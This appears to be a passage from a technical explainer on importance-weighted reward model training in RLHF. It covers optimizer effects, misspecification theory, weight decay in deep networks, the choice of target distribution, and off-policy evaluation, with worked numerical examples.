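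The average weight acts as a multiplier on the learning rate. It is 82 for the five pairs, so plain gradient descent with raw weights would take steps about 82 times as large as usual. The Adam optimizer, which most developers use for language models, divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which largely cancels a constant multiplier. But it adds a small constant to the denominator, typically $10^{-8}$. At 40 nats, the largest raw weight would be around $10^{-10}$, so this constant would dominate the denominator and the reward model would barely train. Scaling the weights to average 1 over the whole dataset solves both problems.

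Adam handles a rare heavy pair less well. Suppose a parameter's gradient is always 1 except for a single batch, where it is 403. With the usual settings, that batch's step is only about three times the normal size, but the spike stays in Adam's running average of squared gradients and cuts later steps to about a thirteenth of their normal size. After 1,000 more batches, steps are still only about an eighth of normal size.

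Gradient clipping shrinks a batch's gradient if its norm exceeds a threshold. It can't replace capping the weights, because it shrinks the contributions of all pairs in the batch by the same factor. If all five pairs are in one batch, the first still has 98% of the weight and the other four contribute almost nothing. In a batch without the first pair, the same four would have their usual influence, so a pair's effect on the reward model depends on which other pairs are in its batch.

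### Evidence from policy-gradient training

The best measurements of unstable weights come from training policies on problems with checkable answers. This training reuses responses from a slightly older policy and weights each token by its probability ratio between the current and older policies. PPO and its variant GRPO also clip the ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Unlike capping, clipping removes a token's gradient once the ratio passes the limit in the direction the update favors.

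*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) measured what happens without this clipping. The gradient norm rose to 20,179% of its normal value, and the gradient's main directions turned by an average of 50.7°. With clipping, the gradient was almost exactly as large as one computed from fresh responses, but the main directions of the two gradients still differed by 47.4°.

Capping the weights without removing any gradients is closer to what a reward model would use, and results have been mixed. CISPO, a policy-training method, caps token ratios this way. In the same study, CISPO reached 74.3% on an arithmetic puzzle with two updates per batch of responses but 55.1% with sixteen. A method with ordinary ratio clipping scored 73.3% with two updates and 74.4% with sixteen. When Bai and colleagues updated the policy that generated responses only once every 64 training steps,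 both CISPO and an unclipped policy gradient improved at first and then lost much of their accuracy on models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. GRPO avoided the collapse, though widening its clipping range from 0.2 to 0.4 on either side of 1 produced larger gradient spikes and a temporary drop in accuracy.

These results only partly apply to reward models. In policy training, each update changes the ratios that weight the next one, so a large update can lead to a larger one. A developer computes a reward model's weights before fitting it and keeps them fixed, which prevents this feedback.

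The reward model's loss also limits the influence of a heavily weighted pair. Before weighting, the loss's slope with respect to the reward difference is never steeper than 1, and it flattens as the model comes to agree with the label. A pair with a weight of 403 starts with a very steep slope, but once the preferred response scores about 6.7 points higher than the other, the slope is no steeper than that of an unweighted pair with equal scores. This makes the gradient less likely to explode, but by then the reward model assigns a 99.9% probability to one labeler's judgment.

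A reward model may face much larger shifts than those caused by slightly outdated responses. In a training run by Li and colleagues, the average size of the log ratio, accumulated from the start of a response, had a median of 0.7 across training steps and never exceeded 1.3. At a shift of 40 nats, the median pair in a preference dataset has a log weight of −80. Changes to the weights that work for slightly outdated responses may therefore fail on old comparisons.

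The finding about direction probably applies to reward models. Capping the weights or raising them to a small power can make the gradient norm look normal even while the reward model trains on a distribution far from the current policy's, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence that the weights have corrected the shift.

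## When do weights change what a reward model learns?

Even with exact weights and unlimited comparisons, weighting changes what a reward model learns only if the model can't match people's preferences on every comparison. Such a model has to make some errors, and the weights determine which comparisons they fall on.

### A reward model that can't fit everything

A model is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters reproduces the true preferences everywhere. Shimodaira showed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) that the best parameters for any misspecified statistical model depend on which inputs are common. Unweighted training on old data therefore gives the wrong parameters for the new inputs, however large the dataset. Shimodaira also showed that the density ratio is the best weight for a misspecified model if the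 dataset is large enough, while equal weights are best for a correctly specified one. For moderate-sized datasets, the best weights lie in between, which is the original reason for tempering them.

Suppose people like longer answers up to 100 tokens and then start to find them wordy. A dataset contains three kinds of comparison, and labelers always follow this preference.

| Comparison | Preferred length | Share of the dataset | Share of the current policy's pairs | Weight |
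|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 against 80 tokens | 80 | 45% | 5% | 0.11 |
| 80 against 100 tokens | 100 | 45% | 15% | 0.33 |
| 100 against 120 tokens | 100 | 10% | 80% | 8 |

A reward model that can only multiply a response's length by a constant slope has to give the same score difference to all three kinds of comparison, because the two responses always differ by 20 tokens. The best-fitting difference is the logarithm of the odds that the longer response wins. In the dataset, the longer response wins 90% of the time, so the difference is $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ and the slope is about +0.11 per token. After weighting, the longer response wins only 20% of the time, so the difference becomes $\ln(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.4$ and the slope becomes about −0.07 per token.

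The unweighted model therefore learns that longer is better and ranks only 20% of the current policy's pairs correctly. The weighted model learns that shorter is better and ranks 80% of those pairs correctly, but only 10% of the pairs in the original dataset, because weighting moves its errors to comparisons that the policy rarely produces.

A more flexible reward model could learn a separate score for each of the four lengths. Each kind of comparison then determines the difference between two neighboring scores. None of the comparisons conflict, so the model ranks all three kinds correctly with or without weights.

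The example also shows how much correction a developer can lose by making the weights more even. With a cap of 2, the simple model's slope is exactly zero. With tempering, the slope becomes negative only if the power is above about 0.6. Ackermann and colleagues' power of 0.001 would produce a difference in weight of at most about 12% at 40 nats. If the comparisons of 100 against 120 tokens counted 12% more than the others, the slope would fall only from 0.110 to 0.104.

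### Why more old comparisons don't help

Ackermann and colleagues apply Shimodaira's argument to reward models. They assume that the reward behind people's choices is generally not one that the reward model can represent. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data-generating policy's pairs, and $\theta^*$ the parameters with the lowest average loss on the current policy's pairs. As the dataset grows, the loss of the unweighted reward model approaches that of $\theta^\circ$. But nothing can beat $\theta^*$ on the current policy's pairs, so

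$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta^*)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ is the average loss on those pairs. The two sides are equal when reinforcement learning begins, because the policies are still the same. Under misspecification, they usually differ after that. Unweighted training is then *inconsistent*, which means that it doesn't approach the right answer even with unlimited data. The policy's updates depend on the learned reward, so they generally become inconsistent too.

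In the length example, the loss on the current policy's pairs is 1.86 for the unweighted model and 0.50 for the weighted one. The unweighted model does worse than a reward model that gives every response the same score, which would have a loss of 0.69. But the inequality alone doesn't prove that weighting helps, because its two sides are also equal whenever the reward model can fit the preferences everywhere.

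Weighted training approaches the right answer if the weights have an upper limit $W$, because the error bound given earlier for capped weights shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. Ackermann and colleagues prove this bound by starting from the standard bound for an unweighted reward model and multiplying each example's loss by its weight. The largest possible loss and its steepest slope can then be up to $W$ times as large, so both terms of the bound gain a factor of $W$.

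For a particular dataset, though, the bound is loose. If all scores lie between −5 and 5, the second term in the earlier example with a cap of 10 is about 0.5, not far below the 0.69 a model would get by guessing.

Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a consistent reward model doesn't guarantee an optimal policy. The length example shows one reason. The weighted model correctly scores 100 tokens above 120, but it also scores 80 above 100 and 60 above 80. A policy trained on these scores would shorten its answers past 100 tokens, the best length. Refitting the reward model then would reverse the slope and send the policy back toward longer answers. Frequent refits would make these swings smaller, but a reward that is linear in length can never rank 100 tokens highest.

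### A reward model that can fit everything

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, make the case against weighting. They study models that can reproduce the true probabilities, fitted by maximum likelihood, which for a reward model means minimizing the usual logistic loss. Under some technical conditions and with enough data, they prove that unweighted training on the old data alone has an excess loss on the new inputs of at most about

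$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\right)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, and $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices for the source and the target. The inverse of $\mathcal{I}_S$ measures how uncertain each parameter is given the source data, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measures how much parameter errors matter on the target inputs. Ge and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no other method can do better by more than a constant factor.

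This result doesn't require the density ratio to be bounded. In one of their examples, a linear regression has $d$ inputs that follow a standard normal distribution in the old data. If the target distribution has the same spread but its mean is shifted by a vector $\alpha$, the trace is $\|\alpha\|^2 + d$. With 100 inputs and a shift of length 10, the trace rises from 100 to 200, so the regression takes about twice as many examples as it would without a shift. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 50 nats, so by the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, an accurate weighted average would take roughly $e^{50}$ examples, or $5\times10^{21}$. The regression takes far fewer because a correct linear model remains correct when extended to new inputs.

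Weighting a correctly specified model is therefore wasteful. Suppose people in the length example preferred longer answers by the same margin at every length, with some random variation in their choices. Weighted and unweighted training would both approach the true slope, but the weighted estimate would have about 6.5 times the variance, the same loss of precision as throwing away 85% of the comparisons.

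Ge and colleagues argue that their result is increasingly relevant in practice because large models are flexible enough to be "approximately" well specified. But they also prove that in some misspecified problems, weighted training approaches the best parameters and unweighted training never does. In at least one such problem, they prove that no method can beat weighting by more than a constant factor.

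*Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008), which introduced KLIEP, objects to the idea that a flexible enough model removes the need for weights, because a very flexible model has high variance. In practice someone has to choose a model that is flexible enough but not too flexible, usually by comparing losses on held-out data. Under covariate shift, those losses are misleading unless they are weighted too.

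Their point applies to reward models even if a developer trains them without weights. In the length example, a developer might be choosing between a reward model that favors longer answers and one that favors shorter answers. On held-out comparisons from the old policy, the first is right 90% of the time and the second 10%. On the current policy's pairs, the first is right 20% of the time and the second 80%, so unweighted validation on the old comparisons would select the wrong model. Weighted validation would select the right one, as long as the policy has stayed close enough to the data for the weighted average to be reliable.

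### Why large networks can ignore weights

Large networks raise a different problem because they can often *separate* their training data. A reward model does this when it scores the preferred response higher in every training pair. This can happen even if some labels are wrong, since a network with enough parameters can memorize them.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested the effect of weights in this situation. They trained a network on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the share classified as dogs had no clear relationship to the weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label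 of a test picture. Agreement was 78% when only the random starting point varied, so changing the weights affected the labels no more than changing the starting point did.

Byrd and Lipton then flipped 5% of the training labels, so that no network could both predict the true classes and fit every label. The weights still had little effect, because the network memorized the flipped labels. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of these experiments on small artificial datasets and the same image dataset, and again found that the effect of the weights faded during training.

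The logistic loss explains why. Let $m$ be the *margin*, the amount by which the preferred response outscores the other. For a large margin, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, so a pair with weight $w$ contributes

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 8 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$, which is a big change when the margin is 1 but negligible when it is 100. Once a network has separated the data, making all its scores more extreme always reduces the loss further, so the margins keep growing and the weights matter less over time.

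For a linear model, training approaches the *maximum-margin* solution, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for parameters of a given size. This solution depends on where the examples are, not on how many copies of each there are, so it stays the same whether an example is given a weight of 8 or included eight times.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that the distance from the maximum-margin solution shrinks at least as fast as $1/\log t$ after $t$ training steps, whatever the weights. Going from a thousand steps to a million only halves this bound, so weights can have an effect for a long time. They also showed that the effect is permanent for a linear model that can't separate the data. The simple length model is an example, because no slope can satisfy all three kinds of comparison.

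### How to restore the effect

L2 regularization penalizes large parameters, which stops the margins from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the importance weights' influence. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, didn't have this effect, probably because it doesn't penalize large parameters. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about using L2 regularization this way because the strength of the penalty then determined how much the importance weights mattered. The theory of importance weighting doesn't specify how strong the penalty should be.

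Training on fewer examples from one class also changed the network's predictions, even though reducing that class's weight did not. A developer could select old comparisons with probabilities proportional to their weights and train only on those. This prevents the network from memorizing the discarded comparisons, but also from learning anything useful from them.

Early stopping works for the same reason as L2 regularization, since it ends training before the margins become large. But neither method guarantees better predictions. Xu and colleagues point out that both methods also change the margins, which can make the network less accurate on new examples.

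Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributed the weights' loss of effect to the loss function rather than the size of the network. They replaced the logistic loss at large margins with one that falls like $1/m$. A weight of 8 then has the same effect as dividing the margin by 8, which still matters at a margin of 100. They proved for linear models that the solution still depends on the weights however long training lasts.

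They tested the new loss on 5,000 pictures of cats and only 500 of dogs, and on a small set of celebrity portraits in which hair color was correlated with gender. On networks that had fitted every training example, the new loss, when weighted, beat the weighted logistic loss by as much as 9% in test accuracy. Weights more extreme than the exact ratios worked better still. In their theoretical analysis, the rarer class needed the cube of the usual weight, which would be 1,000 instead of 10 for the cats and dogs. Using more extreme weights is the opposite of tempering, so advice about how even the weights should be depends on how far training goes. Early stopping improved the results with both losses.

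The logistic loss used to train a reward model comes from the Bradley-Terry model. If a different loss replaced it, score differences would no longer correspond to Bradley-Terry preference probabilities.

### Which case fits reward models?

Reward models are large networks, but developers usually train them for about one epoch, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. Every comparison is new to the model during that epoch, so its accuracy during training can't be much higher than on held-out data. Nie and colleagues' reward model still got more than a quarter of comparisons from the same month wrong, so it was far from separating them.

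Label noise alone doesn't protect a reward model from this problem. Labelers disagree, but if each pair has only one label, a large network could memorize the disagreements as it did the flipped labels of cats and dogs. Stopping after one epoch prevents this. In the closest of these experiments to reward modeling, Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. People normally train BERT on such tasks for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 to settle. Weights should therefore affect a reward model trained for one epoch, but they may lose their effect if a developer trains it for dozens of epochs without regularization.

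Weights can change what a reward model learns without producing the right correction. After one epoch, the model usually hasn't reached the minimum of the weighted loss, so its scores depend on the learning rate as well as the weights. Byrd and Lipton's criticism of L2 regularization applies here too, because settings chosen for other reasons determine how strong the correction is.

If a reward model doesn't separate its data, the remaining question is whether it is misspecified. Size helps, and Gao and colleagues' larger reward models tolerated more optimization, but even a very large model can't represent every pattern of preferences if it gives each response a single score. Suppose three equally large groups of labelers rank three responses from best to worst. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of labelers then prefer A to B, two thirds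 prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, a cycle that no three scores can reproduce.

The best-fitting scores therefore depend on how common each comparison is, even for a reward model that can assign any score to any response. If 45% of the comparisons are A against B, 45% are B against C and 10% are C against A, the fitted score of A is about 0.7 higher than that of C. With shares of 5%, 15% and 80%, C scores about 0.6 higher than A. Weighting the first set of comparisons to match the second would therefore reverse the order of A and C, as it did for the simple length model. Pooling the choices of people who disagree can easily produce preferences that no single set of scores fits exactly, although perfect cycles are unlikely in real data.

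The experiments that use a gold reward model avoid this kind of misspecification, because the gold model's scores determine every label. Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter gold model and always marked the response it scored higher as preferred, so their labels contain no cycles or random disagreement. Any misspecification in those experiments must come from the limits of the reward model being trained. Human comparisons have other sources of misspecification, which could make weights more useful, but they are also noisy, which makes it riskier to put heavy weights on single comparisons.

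Theory also suggests that weights can affect what a network learns even when it is flexible enough to represent the reward. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward that depends on a single hidden direction in a $d$-dimensional input. A two-layer network must find that direction from a stream of new examples, which resembles training for one epoch. Each example's weight is $e^{y/\beta}$, where $y$ is a noisy measurement of its reward and $\beta$ is a temperature. Apart from the noise, this weight is proportional to the density ratio between the best policy under a KL penalty and the policy that produced the data.

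The weights change which patterns the network can detect early in training. For example, suppose the reward is $-u^4 + 6u^2 - 3$, where $u$ is the position along the hidden direction. According to standard theory, unweighted training needs around $d^3$ examples to start finding the direction, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Under the conditions of Higuchi and colleagues' theorem, weighted training needs only around $d$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 1,000 dimensions, that means a thousand examples instead of a billion. The temperature has to stay above a fixed threshold in this phase, because a lower temperature would concentrate the weight on a few misleading examples with high rewards.

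This result is a reason to doubt that a flexible network makes weights unnecessary, since the network may be able to represent the right reward and still not learn it in one pass. But the setting is far from ordinary reward modeling. The network learns from numerical rewards instead of comparisons, its inputs follow a normal distribution, and its weights directly favor high rewards. Ratios between a real policy's probabilities and the SFT model's also reflect irrelevant changes in wording, so they may not help a reward model learn anything useful.

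## Which distribution should the reward model be corrected toward?

The numerator of an importance weight comes from a target distribution. So far that target has been the current policy, which Ackermann and colleagues use, but the policy keeps changing between refits. A developer might instead want a reward model that is accurate for several policies, for the next policy training will produce, or for the best policy training could reach. With unlimited data, the choice matters only if the reward model can't fit people's preferences everywhere.

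### Two policies and several targets

Suppose responses are short, medium or long. Labelers always prefer a medium response to the other two and choose at random between short and long. The reward model's score can only change by a fixed amount, its slope, for each step up in length. Policy A, the current policy, writes 60% medium responses. Policy B, which the next round of training would produce, writes 30%, so A is better.

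The table shows the best-fitting slope for each target, assuming exact weights and unlimited old comparisons. A positive slope favors longer responses, so it ranks B above A.

| Target distribution | Short | Medium | Long | Fitted slope | Policy ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model (no correction) | 60% | 30% | 10% | +0.74 | B |
| Current policy A | 30% | 60% | 10% | +0.72 | B |
| Half SFT model, half A | 45% | 45% | 10% | +0.73 | B |
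| Next policy B | 10% | 30% | 60% | −0.74 | A |
| Half A, half B | 20% | 45% | 35% | −0.07 | A |
| Best policy under a KL penalty | 21% | 76% | 3% | +1.53 | B |

Correcting toward the current policy assumes that the policy won't move far before the next refit. In A's own pairs, comparisons of short and medium responses are three times as common as comparisons of medium and long ones, so a positive slope on length fits best. But that slope gives long responses the highest score, so training then produces more of them.

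Correcting toward a mixture of past and current policies makes sense only if responses the policy now rarely produces still matter, perhaps because training could return to them. If half the target is the SFT model, every old comparison keeps a weight of at least 0.5. The mixture doesn't protect against B, because neither component produces many long responses.

Correcting toward B exposes the mistake before it occurs in training, but the developer has to predict B. Correcting toward a mixture of A and B requires less certainty about which one matters. The weight of a pair then depends on whether both responses must come from the same policy. For example, a pair of long responses has a weight of 1 under A and 36 under B. If each target pair comes from a single policy, as in the table, the pair's weight is the average of the two, 18.5. If each response comes independently from either policy,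 the weight is the square of the average ratio for one response, 3.5² = 12.25.

Surprisingly, the correction in the last row, toward the best policy that training could reach, produces the strongest preference for length. That policy rarely writes long responses, so overrating them adds almost nothing to the reward model's loss. A useful target distribution therefore has to include the bad responses that training might find as well as the good ones the developer wants.

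### A target that moves when the reward model changes

If the developer corrects the reward model toward B, the slope becomes negative and the next round of training favors short responses. The corrected reward model is then accurate for B, a policy that training no longer produces. B came from training against an imperfect reward model, so correcting that model changes the target.

*PARL* (2023) criticizes the usual pipeline for ignoring this dependence and describes RLHF as a bilevel problem, in which one optimization contains another:

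$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(y_1,y_0)\sim \pi^*_\theta}\big[\ell(\theta)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \pi^*_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_\theta] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The inner problem trains a policy on the reward $r_\theta$ (written here with a KL penalty), and the outer problem measures the reward model's loss on that policy's pairs. Changing $\theta$ affects the outer loss by changing both the scores and the pairs the policy generates. Ordinary reward model training accounts only for the change in scores.

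The second effect takes a lot of computation because it depends on how a fully trained policy would respond to a small change in the reward. *SAIL* (2024) notes that this has kept bilevel methods from being practical for language models. It avoids the inner problem by using the formula that links a reward to its best policy. *On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization* (2024) also proposes a formulation that doesn't require differentiating the best policy. Both methods are designed for fresh comparisons from the changing policy, so they don't show that reweighted old comparisons could be used instead. Under the bilevel objective, a reward model can also lower its loss by steering the policy toward response pairs that are easy to predict, whether or not the responses are good.

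A simpler approach is to alternate between training the policy and refitting the reward model. In the three-length example, suppose the developer restarts from the SFT model every round, trains to the best policy under the KL penalty, and refits with exact weights. With $\beta = 1$, the slope goes from 0.74 to 0.12, 0.63, 0.20 and 0.55, and settles near 0.39. With $\beta = 0.5$, it goes from 0.74 to −0.46, 1.8 and −2.7, and keeps oscillating.

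Even when the process settles, the resulting policy can be worse than the one from the first, uncorrected round. At a slope of 0.39, the reward model is the best fit to the policy it produces, but only 35% of that policy's responses are medium, compared with 38% in the first round.

Collecting new comparisons doesn't remove the circularity. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the result "auto-induced distributional shift" and warns that errors can accumulate. Once the policy stops producing varied responses, labelers no longer see the ones that would reveal a mistake.

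*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one will be preferred. An ideal preference model can represent any pattern of choices, including cycles, so unlike the best-fitting reward, it doesn't depend on which policy generated the training responses. With limited data or an imperfect network, it does depend on the policy, though probably less than a reward model does, according to the paper.

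### Tilting the reference model by the reward

The best policy under a KL penalty has a simple formula:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. The exponential tilts the reference model $\pi_0$ toward high rewards, and $\beta$ acts as a temperature. With $\beta = 0.5$, scoring one point higher than another response multiplies a response's probability relative to the other by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, a smaller $\beta$ moves the policy further from the reference and can make it more prone to exploiting errors in the reward.

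If $\pi_0$ generated the old data, the density ratio toward this target is $e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, which a developer can compute from rewards alone, without first training a policy. $Z(x)$ is easy to overlook because shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss but does change $e^{r/\beta}$. If every score for one prompt is a point too high and $\beta$ is 0.1, leaving out $Z(x)$ multiplies the weight of that prompt's pairs by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Estimating $Z(x)$ takes several scored responses per prompt.

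Higuchi and colleagues analyze how this target affects a neural reward model. In their setting, a two-layer network learns from noisy numerical rewards that depend on one hidden direction. The network first finds that direction, then fits its output coefficients to the reward with its first layer frozen. The two phases use separate temperatures.

The first phase explains why weights can help a network find the right feature. In the earlier example, the reward was $-u^4+6u^2-3$, where $u$ is the position along the hidden direction. For normally distributed inputs, this reward has no correlation with either $u$ or $u^2$, so a randomly initialized neuron gets almost no indication of which way to turn. Weighting changes the training signal from the reward $y$ to

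$$y\,e^{y/\beta} = y + \frac{y^2}{\beta} + \frac{y^3}{2\beta^2} + \cdots$$

The squared reward does correlate with $u^2$, so neurons can now detect the direction. Higuchi and colleagues prove that a constant fraction of neurons find the direction at any fixed temperature above a threshold that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. A high temperature weakens the useful term, and in this example doubling the temperature roughly quadruples the number of examples needed. Earlier theory required the temperature to grow with the dimension, which would eventually make the weights almost equal and remove the benefit of weighting.

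In the second phase, the developer can lower the temperature to match the policy that will be deployed. Higuchi and colleagues bound the difference in true reward between a desired tilted policy and the one the learned reward produces. The bound includes error from using a temperature other than the desired one, error from a technical restriction on the inputs, and learning error, which grows as the temperature falls. A temperature is usable if the bound on its learning error stays below a chosen tolerance. The developer picks the usable temperature with the smallest remaining error, ideally the desired temperature itself. More neurons and more data extend the range of usable temperatures.

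They compare two kinds of weight. Label weights, $e^{y/\beta}$, use each example's measured reward. These weights favor examples with positive noise, but in this model that raises the fitted reward by a constant, which doesn't affect the policy. Proxy weights instead use the score of a frozen, imperfect reward model. In the main analysis, this proxy is a network with random output coefficients, though the researchers suggest refreshing it after each block of data.

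Proxy weights shrink the range of usable temperatures. The true reward depends on one direction, so its best inputs form a slab that extends in every other direction, but an imperfect proxy can vary along every direction its neurons use, so its best inputs may cluster around a single point. At low temperatures, nearly all the weight falls on the few examples near that point, where the true reward may not be high.

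Suppose the true reward and the proxy both have smooth, rounded peaks, and the proxy varies along ten directions. The formulas then imply that, if coverage stays the same, halving the temperature without increasing the bound on sampling error takes about 45 times as many examples with label weights and 512 times as many with proxy weights. These figures come from upper bounds on error, and the paper contains no experiments, so the actual increase could be much smaller. Comparison data contain no numerical reward to exponentiate, so a developer who wants to tilt toward high rewards generally has to use a proxy, the case with the larger increase.

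### Planning for the worst case

A developer who can't predict the next policy could train a reward model to do reasonably well on any distribution close to the data. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) minimizes the largest loss over all distributions within a distance $\rho$ of the training data. The distance is total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In each batch, the method moves weight from the pairs with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest. With ten pairs and $\rho = 0.2$, the two lowest-loss pairs get no weight and the highest-loss pair gets three times its usual weight.

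They trained reward models on 400,000 examples and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which one response is known to be better. With a 2-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 72.3% for ordinary training and 72.9% for $\rho = 0.2$, a difference close to the variation between runs. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, while accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. At $\rho = 0.4$, the average dropped to 61.0%.

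These distances are tiny compared with the changes that reinforcement learning causes. Under the log-normal approximation used earlier, a policy only 1 nat from the data-generating policy has a distance of 0.68 between its pairs and the old ones. A radius of 0.2 covers policies up to about 0.06 nats away. The method also treats every direction of change alike, and the hardest pair in a batch may be mislabeled. In the three-length example, a radius of 0.2 gives a slope of exactly zero, because any other slope raises the loss on some of the comparisons and the worst case shifts a fifth of the weight onto them.

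*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) applies pessimism to the rewards instead of the inputs. It gives each response a distribution of possible rewards and trains the policy on $-\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$. If a response is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2 and $\beta = 1$, its effective reward is 0.57, between the worst case of 0 and the average of 1. The method changes how the policy uses uncertain scores and needs no target distribution for fitting the reward model.

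### Fitting a reward model to estimate a policy's value

A developer choosing among a few known policies can correct the reward model toward those policies' distributions alone. This problem predates RLHF and belongs to off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would perform using data that another produced. The *direct method* fits a reward model to the old data and averages its predictions over the new policy's actions. Any errors in those predictions carry over into the estimate.

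A *doubly robust* estimate adds a correction. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, start from the reward model's prediction and then add its errors on the logged actions, weighted by importance:

$$\hat V = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\sum_a \pi_e(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a) + \frac{\pi_e(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

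Here $\pi_e$ is the policy being evaluated and $\pi_b$ is the one that produced the data. The estimate is accurate if either the reward model or the probabilities are correct.

Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, asked how to train the reward model inside this formula. They argue that without knowing the policy under evaluation, nobody can tell which errors matter. If that policy always takes one action in a given situation, ordinary importance weighting gives a logged example of the action a weight of $1/\pi_b$. Farajtabar and colleagues instead minimize the variance of the final estimate, which leads to a weight of

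$$\frac{1-\pi_b}{\pi_b^2}$$

Suppose the old policy took the action with probability $p$ and the reward model's error on it is $e$. The correction is then $e/p$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, so its variance is $e^2(1-p)/p$. Because the action appears in the logged data only with probability $p$, minimizing this variance means weighting its squared error by $(1-p)/p^2$ when it does appear. This gives errors on rare actions more weight than the importance weight $1/p$ does. Both weights are 2 for an action with a probability of 0.5, but for one with a probability of 0.1, the importance weight is 10 and the variance-minimizing weight is 90.

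The experiments used classification datasets turned into decision problems. On a dataset of handwritten digits, with data collected by a policy that acted at random, the doubly robust estimate had a typical error of 0.041 with an unweighted reward model, 0.031 with importance weights, and 0.014 with the variance-minimizing weights. The variance-minimizing weights also gave lower errors in most other tests, though usually by a smaller margin. The best weights for a reward model therefore depend on how its scores will be used, and they aren't always the density ratio.

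### One reward model for several advertising policies

Malmir and colleagues extended this approach to several policies at Meta, where engineers compare candidate systems for choosing ads before testing a few of them on users. They trained one reward model to predict clicks, with a target distribution that mixes all $N$ candidates equally. An impression $z$, meaning a user and the ad shown, has the weight

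$$w(z) = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \frac{p_j(z)}{p_0(z)}$$

where $p_j$ is candidate $j$'s distribution of impressions and $p_0$ the logged one. Auctions, filters and business rules also affect which ad appears, so nobody had recorded the probabilities. Malmir and colleagues ran each candidate on the logged users, estimated the ratios with a classifier and capped the weights.

A simulation with known click rates compared the methods over 350 trials, each with up to six candidates. When the candidates overlapped little with the old data, the direct method picked the best one 81% of the time with the weighted reward model and 67% with an unweighted one. At high overlap, the figures were 98% and 96%. Training a separate weighted model for each candidate did worse than the shared model at every level of overlap. With the doubly robust correction added, the shared model led to the best choice 90% of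 the time at low overlap.

The production results are weaker evidence. The weighted model picked the best of five candidates in 20 of 50 random samples of real traffic, and the unweighted model did so in 18. The weighted model's error in predicting click rates was 11.6%, compared with 14.1% for the unweighted model. The weighted model's top two candidates differed by only 0.15% on average, and their order reversed in 24 of the 50 samples, so Malmir and colleagues concluded that the candidates should go to a live test.

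They also found that the effective sample size can be misleading. When they hid the ads' features from the classifier, it could no longer distinguish the systems and gave every impression the same weight. The effective sample size rose from 59% of the data to 100%, but the weighted model's accuracy in picking the best candidate fell from 90% to 84%.

Clicks are easier to work with than preferences. A click or its absence describes one ad, so its weight contains one ratio per candidate, while the weight for a comparison is a product of two ratios and becomes unstable sooner. The simulated systems also chose from only ten ads at a time. Even so, at low overlap about 43% of the candidates' impressions were of kinds that the logged system rarely produced. For a language model tens of nats from its data, that share would be close to 100%.

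Click rates also have a natural zero, so an engineer can average them over users. Scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero, so two policies' average scores can be compared only on the same prompts. The natural target for choosing between two language models is therefore pairs with one response from each. In the three-length example, that target gives a slope of −0.38, which favors A much more clearly than the slope of −0.07 from mixing A's pairs with B's.

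## How does off-policy corrected reward modeling work, and what did its experiments find?

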